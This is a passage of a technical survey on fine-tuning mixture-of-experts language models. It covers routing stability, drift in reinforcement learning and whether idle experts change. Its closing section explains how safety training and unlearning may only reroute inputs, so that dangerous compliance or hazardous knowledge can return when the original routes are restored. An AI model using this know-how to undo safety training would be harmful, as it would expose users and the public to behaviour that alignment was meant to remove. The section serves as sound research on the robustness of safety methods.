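L_pred is the prediction loss, and L_KL is the KL divergence between the pretrained router's output and the new router's output for the same token. α is the fraction of training completed, so the new router mainly imitates the pretrained one at first and responds more to the data later.

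During the first 20% of training, the router and the attention parameters are trainable. For the next 50%, the attention parameters are frozen, and only the router and each domain's most used experts train. For the final 30%, the router is frozen too, so the experts can adapt to steadier routing. When the router is frozen, α is 0.7, so the pull towards the pretrained outputs still has a weight of 0.3.

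The resulting model averaged 51.6 on the specialised tasks, compared with 46.6 for full fine-tuning on the same mixture. Its average on general benchmarks was 62.4, the same as before training, while full fine-tuning lowered that average to 55.5. Removing the new router reduced the specialised average to 48.9 and the general average to 59.8. Removing the restriction on which experts could train reduced them to 47.3 and 55.6.

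Neither of these tests isolates the final freeze, so its contribution is unknown. The new router lowered scores when Li and colleagues added it to ESFT, whose trainable experts are fixed in advance. The task average fell from 47.2 to 46.8 and the general average from 58.6 to 57.3. They attribute this to tokens going to experts that were not selected for training.

### Anchoring the router softly

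Router anchoring keeps the router trainable but pulls it towards its pretrained weights or outputs. Lee and colleagues compared four ways of doing this. The simplest is a penalty on the weights:

L = L_pred + λ · mean over layers of ‖W − W₀‖²

W₀ is the pretrained router, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty limits how far the router's weights move but has no direct effect on the hidden states.

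The other three use a record of the base model's routing, called a prior. Before training, Lee and colleagues ran every example through the base model and averaged its router probabilities over the question and, separately, over the answer. The result, π, gives each expert's usual share of the probability in that stretch of text. One penalty is the KL divergence between π and the current router's probabilities p for each token:

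Σ πᵢ ln(πᵢ / pᵢ)

Another penalty compares the scores by subtracting the average over experts from both the current scores and ln π, then summing the squared differences. Both penalties pull the routing of every token in an answer towards the same average, whereas Li and colleagues' distillation compares the two routers token by token.

The fourth method adds a bias to the scores during training, before the layer selects its experts:

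z′ᵢ = zᵢ + β bᵢ, where bᵢ = ln πᵢ − the mean of ln π over all experts

Limits on π stop very small or large values from dominating. In the earlier four-expert example, fine-tuning moved expert 2's score to 0.95 and expert 3's to 0.99, so the token went to expert 3. Suppose the base model's average probabilities for the answer were 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The biases are then 0.59, 0.30, −0.10 and −0.79. With β = 1, expert 2's score becomes 1.25 and expert 3's becomes 0.89, so the token stays with expert 2. A large enough difference in the router's own scores could still outweigh the bias. Lee and colleagues tested the trained router without the bias.

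The table gives averages over nine benchmarks and three training runs. Each model trained on 20,000 examples, and none of these runs used a balancing loss.

| Anchor | Moonlight, mathematics | Moonlight, coding | Qwen3-30B-A3B, mathematics | Qwen3-30B-A3B, coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.25 | 33.34 | 56.96 | 64.10 |
| Penalty on weights | 27.69 | 39.35 | 57.39 | 63.93 |
| Penalty on probabilities | 27.50 | 39.27 | – | – |
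| Penalty on scores | 27.24 | 39.81 | – | – |
| Bias on scores | 28.27 | 39.59 | 57.58 | 63.13 |

On Moonlight, all four anchors scored within about a point of each other and roughly six to eight points above plain fine-tuning. Raising λ, the strength of the pull, from 100 to 10,000 changed the overall score by only a quarter of a point on mathematics and one point on coding.

When Moonlight was trained on mathematics, anchoring the router helped it learn the new domain more than it helped protect old abilities. The bias raised its mathematics score from 29.4 to 45.8 and its average on everything else from 15.7 to 19.5.

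Qwen3 showed no clear gain from anchoring. On mathematics, the anchored runs were ahead by less than the variation between runs, and on coding, plain fine-tuning did best. Moonlight's gain also nearly disappeared when it was trained on the larger mathematics dataset of about 94,000 examples, where the bias raised the overall score only from 40.4 to 41.4. DeepSeek-V2-Lite gained between one and two points in single runs. Lee and colleagues do not know which property of a model determines whether anchoring helps.

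Moonlight's large gain is hard to attribute to more stable routes. The weight penalty hardly raised top-k overlap with the base model, so a token kept almost the same number of its original experts with or without it. Moonlight's selection biases may be part of the explanation, because their updates may have continued in the plain runs but stopped in the runs that used Lee and colleagues' method. Qwen3, which has no such biases, showed no reliable gain. A plain Moonlight run with the biases frozen would show whether they contributed to the gain.

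### Turning the prior into a fixed assignment

Lee and colleagues also tested letting the prior alone decide the routing. In this version, the layer selected the experts with the highest values of π and used the router's scores only to compute the gate weights, so every token in an answer went to the same six experts in a given layer. They combined this with shuffled priors, which exchanged the values of π either among experts that the base model tends to select together or among all the experts in the layer.

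The last column shows how closely the groups of experts that the router selects together match those in the base model, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Use of the prior in training (Moonlight) | Overall score, mathematics | Overall score, coding | Similarity of expert groups, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft bias | 28.27 | 39.59 | 0.631 |
| Soft bias, shuffled within groups | 27.23 | 38.96 | 0.632 |
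| Fixed assignment | 24.08 | 31.54 | 0.634 |
| Fixed assignment, shuffled within groups | 18.77 | 24.87 | 0.634 |
| Fixed assignment, shuffled across groups | 3.59 | 17.96 | 0.642 |

With the soft bias, shuffling within groups lowered scores by a point or less, although it changed about half of the experts that the prior favoured. The same shuffle lowered scores far more with a fixed assignment. Without shuffling, the fixed assignment beat plain fine-tuning on mathematics but was slightly worse on coding, though this was a single run.

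Sending tokens to experts outside the usual group seems much more harmful than exchanging experts within it. Under the fixed assignment, the wider shuffle lowered scores by 15 points more on mathematics and 7 more on coding than the shuffle within the group. However, the wider shuffle also changed more of the favoured experts, about 90% compared with 46% on mathematics and 60% on coding, so some of the extra damage may come from the number of changes rather than the distance between the experts.

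Lee and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning should loosely preserve the model's inherited routing. But the collapse has another possible cause. They applied the fixed assignment only in training and restored normal routing for the tests, so the experts trained on one set of tokens and were tested on another. The shuffled assignments would make this mismatch worse. The collapse is also weak evidence against freezing the router, because a frozen router still chooses experts separately for each token. The study's main comparison does not include a frozen router.

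The results give a clearer reason not to use closeness to the base model's routing as a target. The similarity of expert groups stayed between 0.631 and 0.642 in every row of the table, while the mathematics score ranged from 28 to below 4. Changing the random starting point of the grouping algorithm altered the similarity by about 0.03 on average, which is more than the difference between any two rows. An engineer who fine-tuned for the highest similarity could therefore choose the worst model in the table. Top-k overlap was little better, since it barely reflected the gain from anchoring. In the rounding study, routing that was closer to the original came with a higher loss.

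### When an answer takes one route and its training update another

Reinforcement learning adds another reason to keep routes stable. The model generates an answer, and training then processes that answer to compute the update. Many systems run these two steps in separate programs, often at different numerical precision, and the model may have changed in between. The same token can therefore reach different experts in the two steps.

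The update depends on comparing the two steps. Common methods weight each token by the ratio

w = (probability under the current model) / (probability when the model generated the answer)

Training normally limits this ratio, for example to between 0.8 and 1.2, so that old answers cannot cause large updates. If a change of experts raises a token's probability from 0.4 to 0.6, the ratio jumps to 1.5. Such jumps make training less stable, and in bad cases the model's performance collapses.

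One remedy is to record the experts used during generation and replay them in training. *Router Drift Control* analyses how this affects the gradient. Suppose the four-expert layer used experts 1 and 2 for a token during generation, but its router now selects experts 1 and 3. Replay runs experts 1 and 2 again, with gate weights computed from the current scores, so neither expert 3 nor its score receives a gradient from this token. Replay keeps the choice of experts the same in generation and training, but it trains the model on a route that it would no longer take.

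Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Stable and Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mixture-of-Experts*, tried freezing the router, replaying only its earlier choice of experts, and replaying its earlier scores as well. None of the three made training satisfactorily stable. The model had only 385 million parameters and selected one of eight experts per token, so the result may not apply to larger models.

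They propose reducing the weight of tokens whose routing has shifted. For each token, they compare the current router's probabilities r with the old router's probabilities r₀, for the experts that the old router selected:

γ = exp(−average of |ln r − ln r₀|)

The average runs over these experts and all layers. γ is 1 if nothing has changed and 0.5 if every probability has halved. The method multiplies the token's limited ratio by γ, which it treats as a constant so that training cannot raise γ directly. In the small model, letting gradients pass through γ made training collapse after about 40 steps. A lower limit on γ keeps it from reducing a token's contribution to zero. Limits of 0.5 and 0.8 worked about equally well on Qwen3-30B-A3B, while 0.2 slowed learning.

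On five mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-30B-A3B averaged 74.2 before training. GRPO, a standard method that compares several answers to the same question, lowered this to 71.5. Two variants that average the token ratios over the whole answer both reached 76.4, and Zhang and colleagues' method reached 77.1. Most of the improvement over GRPO therefore came from averaging the ratios, which does not involve the router, while weighting by routing shift added 0.7 points.

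*Router Drift Control* instead discards the answers whose routing has changed most. It scores each answer by comparing how load is distributed across the experts during generation and during training, using the total variation distance averaged over all layers. Among answers of similar length, it drops the 8% with the highest scores. The current router chooses the experts for the remaining answers.

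The paper tests this on Qwen3-30B-A3B, in combination with a cap on the probability ratios. The next table shows average scores on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a school mathematics competition, under three schedules. The first makes one update per batch of 2,048 answers. The second makes 16 smaller updates, so later updates use answers from an increasingly outdated model. The third runs generation and training at the same time.

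| Method | One update per batch | 16 updates per batch | Generation and training in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.5 | 46.7 | 57.1 |
| GRPO with replay | 70.2 | 54.9 | 60.9 |
| GRPO with capped ratios | 75.7 | 66.8 | 59.9 |
| GRPO with capped ratios and filtering | 75.5 | 72.1 | 65.4 |

With one update per batch, neither replay nor filtering helped. When training used outdated answers, replay added about eight points to plain GRPO with 16 updates per batch and about four in parallel training. Filtering added a little over five points to capped ratios in both cases. Results were less consistent on a logic benchmark, where filtering raised the score by eight points with 16 updates per batch but lowered it slightly in parallel training.

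The comparison with replay gives filtering an advantage, because only the filtered runs had capped ratios. Replay with capped ratios might have done better. Both tests of replay also come from researchers proposing a competing method. The scores are each run's best at any point in training, which can hide a later decline and makes small differences unreliable.

It is also uncertain whether the filter works because it measures routing. No run in the comparison dropped 8% of answers at random, or the 8% whose token probabilities changed most. Answers with unusual routing may be the most outdated ones, which another measure could identify equally well. The drift score also compares only loads, so it can miss changes in which tokens within an answer swap experts.

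## Do rarely selected experts stay as they were?

Fine-tuning can alter both an expert's parameters and its contribution to the model's output, even if the expert processes few of the fine-tuning tokens. The contribution can change even if every parameter stays the same, because it also depends on the expert's input, its gate weight and the other experts that run alongside it.

### How often a rarely selected expert trains

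If the router sends an expert no tokens from a batch, the prediction error gives that expert's parameters a gradient of exactly zero. But a batch contains many tokens, and even a rarely selected expert usually gets some.

Let p be the expert's load and B the number of token assignments its layer makes per update. If the assignments were independent of one another, the chance that none of them went to this expert would be

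(1 − p)^B ≈ exp(−pB)

| Load p | Assignments per update, B | Expected assignments to the expert | Chance of an update with no gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 16,384 | 16.4 | Less than one in ten million |
| 0.0001 | 16,384 | 1.6 | 19% |
| 0.0001 | 4,096 | 0.4 | 66% |

These batches are small. In a model that selects eight experts per token, 16,384 assignments come from 2,048 tokens and 4,096 from 512. The loads are also very low. A load of 0.001 is about a sixteenth of an equal share in OLMoE, which is 0.0156. Even in the last row, the expert would train in about a third of updates, or roughly 260 of the 782 in a run like those of Lee and colleagues.

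Assuming that selections are independent makes the expert's training look steadier than it is. A text about one subject repeats words, and similar tokens tend to go to the same experts, so selections come in clusters. If they came in clusters of 20, the chance in the first row would rise to exp(−16.4/20), or 44%. The expert would then receive no tokens in many updates and more tokens in the rest.

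Loads this low do occur on narrow text. In *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism*, Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues (2026) measured routing on a task that sorts online comments under five labels. The least-used half of a layer's experts received 2% to 13% of the routing on average, depending on the model and the prompt. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, where that half has 64 experts, this range corresponds to an average p of 0.0003 to 0.002. They also counted about 8 of the 128 experts in an average layer as dead on 500 comments (roughly 76,500 tokens). So some experts may well receive no tokens during a small fine-tune, but most of the lightly loaded ones will receive some.

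Balancing increases this exposure. In the earlier 8-expert example, each of the six experts that code rarely uses receives 3.3% of the load, and perfect balancing would raise that to 12.5%. Each would then train on nearly four times as many code tokens, most of which suit other experts better. The balancing loss depends only on the router's scores, so it does not directly update the experts in its own layer, but those experts receive prediction gradients from the tokens it diverts to them. An engineer who wants the rarely used experts to stay as they are has another reason to turn balancing off.

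### Why movement does not shrink in proportion to load

He, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning*, argue that rarely selected experts barely train. If a token selects an expert with probability q, the expert's average gradient is q times what it would be if every token selected it. They also calculate that the expert receives about Tq updates over T steps. They call the combined effect gradient starvation.

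The point about the gradient is correct, but the update count is based on one token per update, whereas real training combines thousands. The researchers' example configuration uses batches of 32 texts and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which selects six experts per token. If the texts averaged 200 tokens, each layer would make 38,400 assignments per update. An expert with a load of 0.001 would then receive a gradient in practically every update, as often as the busiest expert.

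A smaller gradient does not necessarily mean a smaller change either. Their configuration uses AdamW, a variant of Adam, the most common optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights). For each weight θ with gradient g, Adam keeps two running averages:

m ← 0.9m + 0.1g

v ← 0.999v + 0.001g²

θ ← θ − η m / (√v + ε)

Here η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Adam also corrects both averages for starting at zero. If every gradient were 100 times smaller, m and √v would both be 100 times smaller, and the step would stay the same. Smaller gradients shrink the step only when they are so small that ε matters.

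Load still matters, because a gradient from few tokens is noisier. Suppose the gradients from single tokens have a mean of μ and a standard deviation of σ, and the expert receives n tokens per update. Their sum has a mean of nμ and a standard deviation of σ√n. Adam's average step in the consistent direction, as a fraction of η, is then roughly

nμ / √(n²μ² + nσ²) = 1 / √(1 + σ²/(nμ²))

If σ is 30 times μ, this fraction is 0.96 for an expert with 10,000 tokens per update, 0.32 for one with 100 and 0.03 for one with a single token. Cutting the load by a factor of 10,000 therefore reduces the consistent movement by a factor of about 29. When noise dominates, the consistent movement is proportional to the square root of the load. The noise also moves the weights, but these movements partly cancel out over many updates.

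He, Ding and colleagues measured smaller gradients in ordinary routed experts than in experts they forced to run on every token. With plain gradient descent, smaller gradients would mean proportionally smaller weight changes. That proportion doesn't hold with AdamW, so only comparing the weights before and after training could show how much less the routed experts moved.

### When no token arrives

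Whether an expert changes in an update where it receives no tokens depends on whether the software records its gradient as zero or as missing. In PyTorch, the library behind most of this research, the optimizer skips a parameter whose gradient is missing but still takes a step when the gradient is zero, according to the documentation. By default, PyTorch sets gradients to missing when it clears them before each update.

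If an expert has its own weight matrices and the code never calls it, it gets no gradient. Many faster implementations instead store all of a layer's experts in one large tensor. Back-propagation then returns a gradient for the whole tensor, with zeros for the idle experts, and the optimizer processes those experts along with the rest.

If an idle expert was trained earlier in the run, its running average of gradients, m, is not yet zero, so Adam keeps moving it. In a demonstration from the PyTorch forum discussion *Does optimizer skip update of parameters with requires_grad=False?*, a weight moved from −2.61 to −3.19 in an update with a learning rate of 1 and a gradient of exactly zero.

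Whether gradients are missing or zero can matter a great deal for an expert that receives just one token. Suppose the token arrives at update 500. If the gradients before and after it are missing, Adam's first and only update to the expert moves each affected weight by η. If they are zeros, v averages the new squared gradient with 499 zeros, so √v is small compared with the gradient. The first step is about 2η, and m keeps moving the weight for a few dozen more updates, to a total of about 20η, which is as far as 20 updates with a perfectly steady gradient could move it.

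AdamW also applies weight decay, which multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ sets the strength of the decay. Weights still decay when their gradient is zero, but not when it is missing. With η = 0.00001 and λ = 0.1, the weights shrink by one part in a million per step, or about 0.1% over a thousand steps. An expert typically multiplies its input by three matrices, so its output would fall by roughly 0.3%.

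Even this small change may disappear when the engineer saves the model. Most open models store their weights as bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which neighbouring numbers differ by 0.4% to 0.8%. A weight that started exactly on one of these values and shrank by 0.1% rounds back to its original value. A saved expert that no token ever selected can therefore be identical to the original in every bit. The change caused by a single stray token is large enough to survive the rounding, because 20η is 0.0002, or 1% of a typical weight of 0.02.

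### Weight changes measured in practice

There are few published measurements of how much each expert's weights change. He, Li and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed ones in *Audio-DeepThinker*. The team used reinforcement learning to teach Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B to reason about sounds before answering questions. They trained all the parameters in two stages, then divided the size of the change in each weight matrix by the size of the original matrix.

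| Relative weight change | Router, first layer | Experts, first layer | Router, near the last layer | Experts, near the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage | 0.0003 | 0.0011 | 0.0018 | 0.0006 |
| Second stage | 0.0002 | 0.0008 | 0.0016 | 0.0005 |

The routers changed about three times as much as the experts near the end of the network, but about a quarter as much in the first layer. He, Li and colleagues conclude that the model learned new routing and that the experts' knowledge stayed largely intact.

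A map of all 6,144 experts gives more direct evidence about the idle ones. In the first 17 layers, all experts changed by similar, moderate amounts. In the last dozen, large groups hardly changed, while a scattered minority changed moderately. Uneven load would produce this pattern, since load usually becomes more concentrated with depth. But the researchers did not compare the changes with each expert's load, so the link to load is an inference.

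The map also affects how to read the three-to-one ratio. An average expert change of 0.0006 could mean that every expert changed by that amount, or that half changed by 0.0012 and the rest not at all. The experts that processed most of the tokens may therefore have changed nearly as much as the router. The router also receives a gradient from every token, which gives its updates a steadier direction. And a relative change of 0.0018 in a small matrix need not affect the output more than a change of 0.0006 spread over about two thousand times as many parameters. The measurements support the claim that the routers changed, but showing that rerouting produced the new reasoning ability would require a test that restores the original routes.

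Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, scored each neuron inside the experts by the size of its contribution to the layer's output on a fixed set of texts, including the effect of the gate weight. They ranked the neurons in each layer before and after supervised fine-tuning. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.97 in OLMoE and 0.85 in Instella, another open model. For whole experts, it was 0.99 and 0.91. Later stages, such as preference tuning, changed very little.

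The experts and neurons that were important before supervised fine-tuning mostly remained important afterwards, especially in OLMoE. But this was broad instruction training, and fine-tuning on narrow data may have different effects. The score also combines routing and weights. A neuron in a rarely selected expert ranks low because few tokens reach it, and it would still rank low even if its weights had changed a lot.

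The same study shows that load is an unreliable sign of stability, because an expert's load can stay almost the same while training reorganises what happens inside it. During OLMoE's pretraining, the researchers identified 209 transitions between checkpoints in which at most 5% of the load moved between experts, yet the correlation of neuron rankings was below 0.90.

### The same parameters with a different effect

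Before fine-tuning, an expert contributes g E(h) to a token, where g is its gate weight and h is the hidden state. Afterwards, it contributes g′ E(h′). If the expert's parameters have not changed, E is still the same function, but the gate weight and the hidden state may both have changed.

Suppose an expert has a single neuron and returns max(0, h₁ − 0.45h₂) × (10, 0). For the hidden state (1, 2) from the toy layer, the neuron's value is 0.1 and the expert returns (1, 0). In the earlier example of routing drift, this hidden state moved to (0.95, 2.05), which lowers the neuron's value to 0.0275 and the expert's output to (0.275, 0). If the expert's gate weight also falls from 0.27 to 0.20, its contribution drops from 0.27 to 0.055. The expert has lost about four fifths of its effect on this token, although its parameters haven't changed. Real experts have hundreds or thousands of neurons,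 so most of them respond less abruptly.

A rarely selected expert's effect also depends on the rest of the model. In pretraining, each expert learned to complement the experts usually selected with it. If fine-tuning changes one of those experts, or the router replaces it with another, the same output is added to different ones. The later layers that process the sum may also have changed.

Aleksandrov and colleagues provide the clearest demonstration because they froze every model weight. They adapted Qwen3-30B-A3B and gpt-oss-20b to the comment-sorting task by automatically rewriting the instruction, adding learned vectors to the input (prompt tuning) or supplying learned vectors to every layer's attention (prefix tuning). Qwen3's score rose from 0.47 to between 0.73 and 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1. Rewriting the instruction moved only a few percent of the comments' load to different experts,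 and the learned vectors moved two to four times as much.

Some experts behaved very differently as a result, even though every parameter was the same as before. The study tracked a few "super experts", which occasionally produce extremely large outputs. These outputs create very large entries in the hidden state that draw much of the model's attention to the first few tokens. In the second layer of Qwen3, the largest output of one such expert fell from 458 to 0.55 under one version of prefix tuning. In gpt-oss-20b, the largest output of another fell from 43,000 to 189.

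Retraining only the router, with everything else frozen, also changes behaviour substantially. Aleksandrov and colleagues report that it recovers most of the gain from adapting the prompt.

An idle expert can also start to receive a different kind of text. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* classified experts by whether they processed mainly Hebrew, mainly English or both. After further pretraining on text enriched with Hebrew, Qwen3 had 87 shared experts out of 128, and one version of Nemotron had 127. Both models had fewer language-specific experts than before. The exact counts are hard to interpret because Qwen3 has 128 experts in each of 48 layers. The counts must either describe only one layer or combine layers, which makes routing look more even. Still, the shift towards shared experts means that an idle expert that had rarely processed Hebrew could begin to do so, and its effect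 on Hebrew text would grow whether or not its weights had changed.

### Idle experts can matter without needing training

Changes to rarely selected experts would hardly matter if those experts did nothing useful. To test whether they are useful, He, Ding and colleagues deleted the least-used experts from two models they had not fine-tuned, then measured the average score on seven sets of arithmetic and algebra problems.

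| | gpt-oss-20b | DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Complete model | 77.9 | 79.7 |
| Busiest 75% of experts kept | 64.5 | 69.4 |
| Busiest 50% of experts kept | 37.6 | 60.4 |
| All experts kept, one fewer selected per token | 76.0 | 73.8 |

Deleting the least-used quarter of experts lowered both models' scores by more than ten points. The gpt-oss result is more convincing, because selecting three experts instead of four lowered its score by only about two points. DeepSeek-Coder's pattern looks odd. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 82.6 to 57.9 when the layer selected five experts instead of six, but only to 54.3 with three. The complete model may have run under different conditions, in which case the table overstates the damage from deleting experts.

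A few vital experts could account for such losses. Aleksandrov and colleagues removed the least-used half of the experts in each layer of Qwen3. Of the eight versions they tested, four had scores that fell by about 0.02 or less, and one improved. Two others produced no readable answers because all three super experts had been removed. When the researchers removed the same number of experts but kept those three, the scores recovered to 0.80 and 0.77, close to the original 0.82 and 0.81.

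This does not explain gpt-oss-20b. Removing the least-used half of its experts lowered the prompt-tuned versions' scores by 0.19 to 0.29, while removing only its two super experts lowered them by at most 0.06. The rest of the idle experts are evidently useful collectively. *Federated Fine-Tuning of Sparsely-Activated Large Language Models on Resource-Constrained Devices* (2025) reports similar evidence from LLaMA-MoE, where discarding the experts that were not being tuned made the fine-tuned model's answers noticeably worse.

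These results are compatible with Manzoni's finding that adapters on the busiest quarter of the experts worked as well as adapters on all of them, because Manzoni left the other experts in place. On school mathematics, the busiest quarter received 57% of the assignments in OLMoE and only 34% in Qwen1.5-MoE. The rest went to experts without adapters, which kept their original weights. Deleting an expert removes what it learned in pretraining, and a narrow task can depend on that knowledge even when it doesn't require training the expert further.

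The audio study is consistent with both, because it measured where the weights changed, not which experts the model needed. A model can learn a new skill by changing its routers and a minority of its experts while still relying on all the others. Zhou and colleagues' neuron scores suggest why so many experts are useful for any one subject. The experts most associated with a domain held between 66% and 83% of the neurons important only to that domain. The rest were scattered among experts associated mainly with other domains.

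He, Ding and colleagues drew a different conclusion from the pruning results, which is that fine-tuning should gather the idle experts' knowledge in one place. Their method, ExpertCondenser, makes two of the experts in each layer process every token. Unlike DeepSeek's shared experts, these "condenser experts" still receive a gate weight from the router. A selection bias gradually steers tokens away from the experts that the task uses least, and there is no balancing loss. Adding these parts one at a time gave the following average scores on the same seven sets of problems:

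| | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen1.5-MoE |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning with a balancing loss | 65.3 | 56.4 |
| Balancing loss removed | 70.4 | 59.0 |
| Selection bias added | 71.2 | 59.4 |
| Condenser experts added | 73.1 | 63.4 |

For DeepSeek-V2-Lite, most of the gain came from removing the balancing loss, which is further evidence against balancing in narrow fine-tuning. For Qwen1.5-MoE, more than half of the gain came from the condenser experts.

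The method evidently helps a model learn the task, but the claim that it preserves the idle experts' knowledge is weaker. Nothing in the training copies that knowledge, because the condenser experts learn from the fine-tuning tokens like any other experts, and those tokens don't contain an idle expert's knowledge of other subjects. The researchers' evidence is that scores fell when they stopped forcing the condenser experts to run after training. But any model trained with two experts always on would probably lose accuracy without them, whatever those experts had learned.

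### The answer for each kind of fine-tuning

Whether an idle expert's parameters survive depends mainly on what the engineer allows to train.

| Method | If no fine-tuning token selects the expert | If a few tokens select it |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | Unchanged, or very slightly smaller through weight decay | Its weights change, usually less than a busy expert's |
| Adapters on every expert | Unchanged | Its original weights stay, but its adapter alters what it computes |
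| Adapters on attention only | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Training only chosen experts | Unchanged | Unchanged, unless it is one of those chosen |

In every row, the expert's effect on the output can still change.

Full fine-tuning protects rarely selected experts the least, because most experts receive some tokens and Adam turns even a small gradient into a sizable step. Still, the near-zero changes in the later layers of the audio model suggest that many experts can stay almost unchanged, at least at that study's very low learning rate of 0.000001. Supervised fine-tuning often uses a rate ten times higher.

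With LoRA adapters, an expert that no token selects keeps exactly its original behaviour. The adapter's correction to the expert's weights is the product of two thin matrices, one of which normally starts at zero, so the correction stays at zero until the expert receives a gradient. Weight decay shrinks only this correction, which moves the expert back towards its pretrained behaviour, whereas in full fine-tuning it pulls the expert's weights away from their pretrained values, towards zero.

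However, adapters usually train at much higher learning rates. Manzoni used 0.0004, which is 40 times the rate in He, Ding and colleagues' example. A few unrepresentative tokens could therefore give a rarely selected expert a poor correction. Manzoni hypothesizes that this explains why, in five of six combinations of model and task, results varied less between runs when only the busiest quarter of experts had adapters. For Qwen1.5-MoE on database queries, the standard deviation fell from 1.4 to 0.5 percentage points. In the sixth combination, it rose. Testing the hypothesis would take a run that adds adapters to some idle experts while keeping the total number of adapters fixed.

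ESFT trains only chosen experts and freezes everything else, which gives the firmest guarantee that the other experts' parameters stay the same. Wang and colleagues still let tokens go to any expert, trained or not. With the 20% threshold, about four fifths of the task's assignments therefore go to frozen experts.

ESFT also kept more of DeepSeek-V2-Lite's general ability than LoRA did. LoRA, with adapters on nearly every weight matrix, lowered the average on general benchmarks from 62.4 to 59.1, almost as much as full fine-tuning did. Freezing the original weights evidently did little to preserve general ability, because the adapters still changed what the experts and attention layers computed.

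Freezing the unselected experts did not always prevent losses, though. With the version of ESFT that selects experts by gate weight, the average score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, fell from 74.0 to 68.2, almost as low as with full fine-tuning (67.9). Scores varied widely with the training task. Since only the selected experts had changed, the damage must have started with them. Ordinary text uses those experts too, and their altered outputs reach every later layer.

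He, Ding and colleagues found an even larger loss when they fine-tuned OLMoE on everyday reasoning and tested it on mathematics. The average score fell from 17.8 to 11.3 with ordinary fine-tuning, 11.9 with ExpertCondenser and 11.7 with ESFT, so freezing the less-used experts made almost no difference. This evidence is weaker than the original ESFT study's because the base model was already poor at these problems. The researchers also used their own version of ESFT, which they describe as training the router. If the router was trained, it may have sent mathematical text to different experts afterwards, even though the experts that used to process it were intact.

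## When safety training and unlearning work by rerouting

Most fine-tunes benefit when the experts they hardly use keep their old behaviour. But safety training and unlearning are meant to remove something, such as a willingness to help with dangerous requests or knowledge of how to attack computer networks. Fine-tuning may suppress it by rerouting, sending inputs to other experts while leaving the original ones largely unchanged. The unwanted behaviour then stays in the model and can return if a later change sends the inputs back.

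### Two ways to lower the same loss

In the four-expert layer used earlier, expert 1 processes the token with a gate weight of 0.73 and returns (2, 1), and expert 2 processes it with a gate weight of 0.27 and returns (−1, 3). Suppose the model is more likely to comply with a dangerous request when the second entry of the layer's output is larger. The two experts add 0.73 × 1 + 0.27 × 3 = 1.54 to that entry.

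Training can lower this figure by rewriting expert 2, for example until it returns (1, −1), so that the experts add only 0.46. It can also raise expert 3's router score from 0.8 to just above 1.0, so that expert 3 replaces expert 2. Expert 3 already returns (1, −1), so the layer's output is the same in both cases. The model's answer to this token cannot show which change took place, but sending the token back through its original experts can:

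| | Experts used | Added to the second entry | Added when experts 1 and 2 run again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 1 and 2 | 1.54 | 1.54 |
| After rewriting expert 2 | 1 and 2 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| After rerouting to expert 3 | 1 and 3 | 0.46 | 1.54 |

### Why the router can be the easier path

Zhu and colleagues argue that rerouting is often the easier way to lower an unlearning loss, because one linear map controls every expert in the layer. In the toy layer, a change of length 0.09 in expert 3's router row is enough to cause the swap, while the rewrite has to move expert 2's output by about 4.5. The researchers also observed larger gradients for the routers than for the experts, but this is weaker evidence because they trained with AdamW, which largely evens out differences in gradient size.

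Unlearning may be especially prone to rerouting. As explained earlier, training cannot look for a suitable replacement expert, but many unlearning methods only raise the prediction loss on the unwanted text, and almost any unsuitable expert will do that. Fewer swaps work for safety training because the replacement must help produce a refusal.

Training the routers alone can be enough. In *SEUF*, Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) applied gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the text to be forgotten, to different parts of two models. They measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP, a multiple-choice test with four options per question, and general ability with MMLU. Guessing scores 0.25 on both.

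| Parameters trained | Qwen1.5-MoE: hazardous | Qwen1.5-MoE: general | DeepSeek-V2-Lite: hazardous | DeepSeek-V2-Lite: general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| Routers and experts | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Routers only | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Experts only | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.34 |

Training only the routers reduced accuracy on hazardous questions to chance. It also destroyed most of the models' general ability, as did training only the experts. Rerouting alone can therefore satisfy an unlearning loss, but these results don't show that training tends toward rerouting when it can update both the routers and the experts.

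### Restoring the original routes after safety training

*Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* tests for rerouting directly. The researchers trained all of OLMoE's parameters to refuse three types of dangerous request that it had previously failed to refuse. They recorded which experts the original model selected in each layer as it read a request, then made the fine-tuned model use the same experts while reading it. The fine-tuned model selected its own experts while writing its answer, and another language model judged whether the answer was harmless.

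They did the same with a model trained with their own method, RASA, which freezes the router while training only the experts it identifies as responsible. The table shows the share of harmless answers.

| Type of request | Original model | Full fine-tuning, own routes | Full fine-tuning, original routes | RASA, own routes | RASA, original routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.47 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
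| B | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| C | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

The fully fine-tuned model lost between half and three quarters of its improvement when it used the original routes. The paper also reports a drop of about 0.4 for Mixtral-8x7B, an older model that selects two of eight experts.

The RASA model is a control for harm caused by restoring the old routes. Using old routes with new weights combines experts with hidden states and other experts they did not encounter in training, which could break refusals even if training had rewritten the right experts. But restoring the routes lowered the RASA model's score by only 0.04 to 0.06. A second judge model rated RASA's answers 0.04 to 0.05 lower than the first did, so differences of this size mean little.

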